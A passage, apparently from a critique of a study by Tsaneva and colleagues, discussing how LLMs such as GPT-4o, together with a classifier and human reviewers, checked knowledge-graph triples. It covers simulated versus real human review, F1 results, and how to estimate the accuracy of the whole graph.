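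The human checks in this experiment were simulated. For each triple sent for human review, the researchers picked one of the three existing expert labels at random. The simulated reviewers were bound to do well because the correct answer was the majority of those same three labels.

In a second experiment, four PhD researchers who hadn't worked on the graph checked triples from a subset of 600. They settled 72 disputes between GPT-4o and the classifier, and F1 rose from 75% to 77%. When GPT-4o settled the uncertain cases itself, F1 was also 77%. Scores with and without people were also similar for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79% either way) and Llama 3.3 70B (78% with people and 77% without).

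Tsaneva and colleagues conclude that the mixed workflows offer the best balance, but the human raters added almost nothing in the more realistic experiment. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because the new raters were less senior. The raters could also read the source papers, and they may have applied a stricter standard than the original experts. Careful raters can also disagree about questions such as whether "text classification" "includes" text processing.

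The human workload would also be a problem on the full graph, which has 41 million statements. Even if only 1% of them were disputed, people would have 410,000 to check, so the graph's owner would have to start with the ones that matter most to users.

Checking only the disputed triples also misses errors that neither the classifier nor GPT-4o catches. The graph's owner could estimate how common these are by having people label a random sample of the undisputed triples as well. Averaging the accuracies of the disputed and undisputed triples, weighted by the number of triples in each group, would then give an estimate of the whole graph's accuracy.
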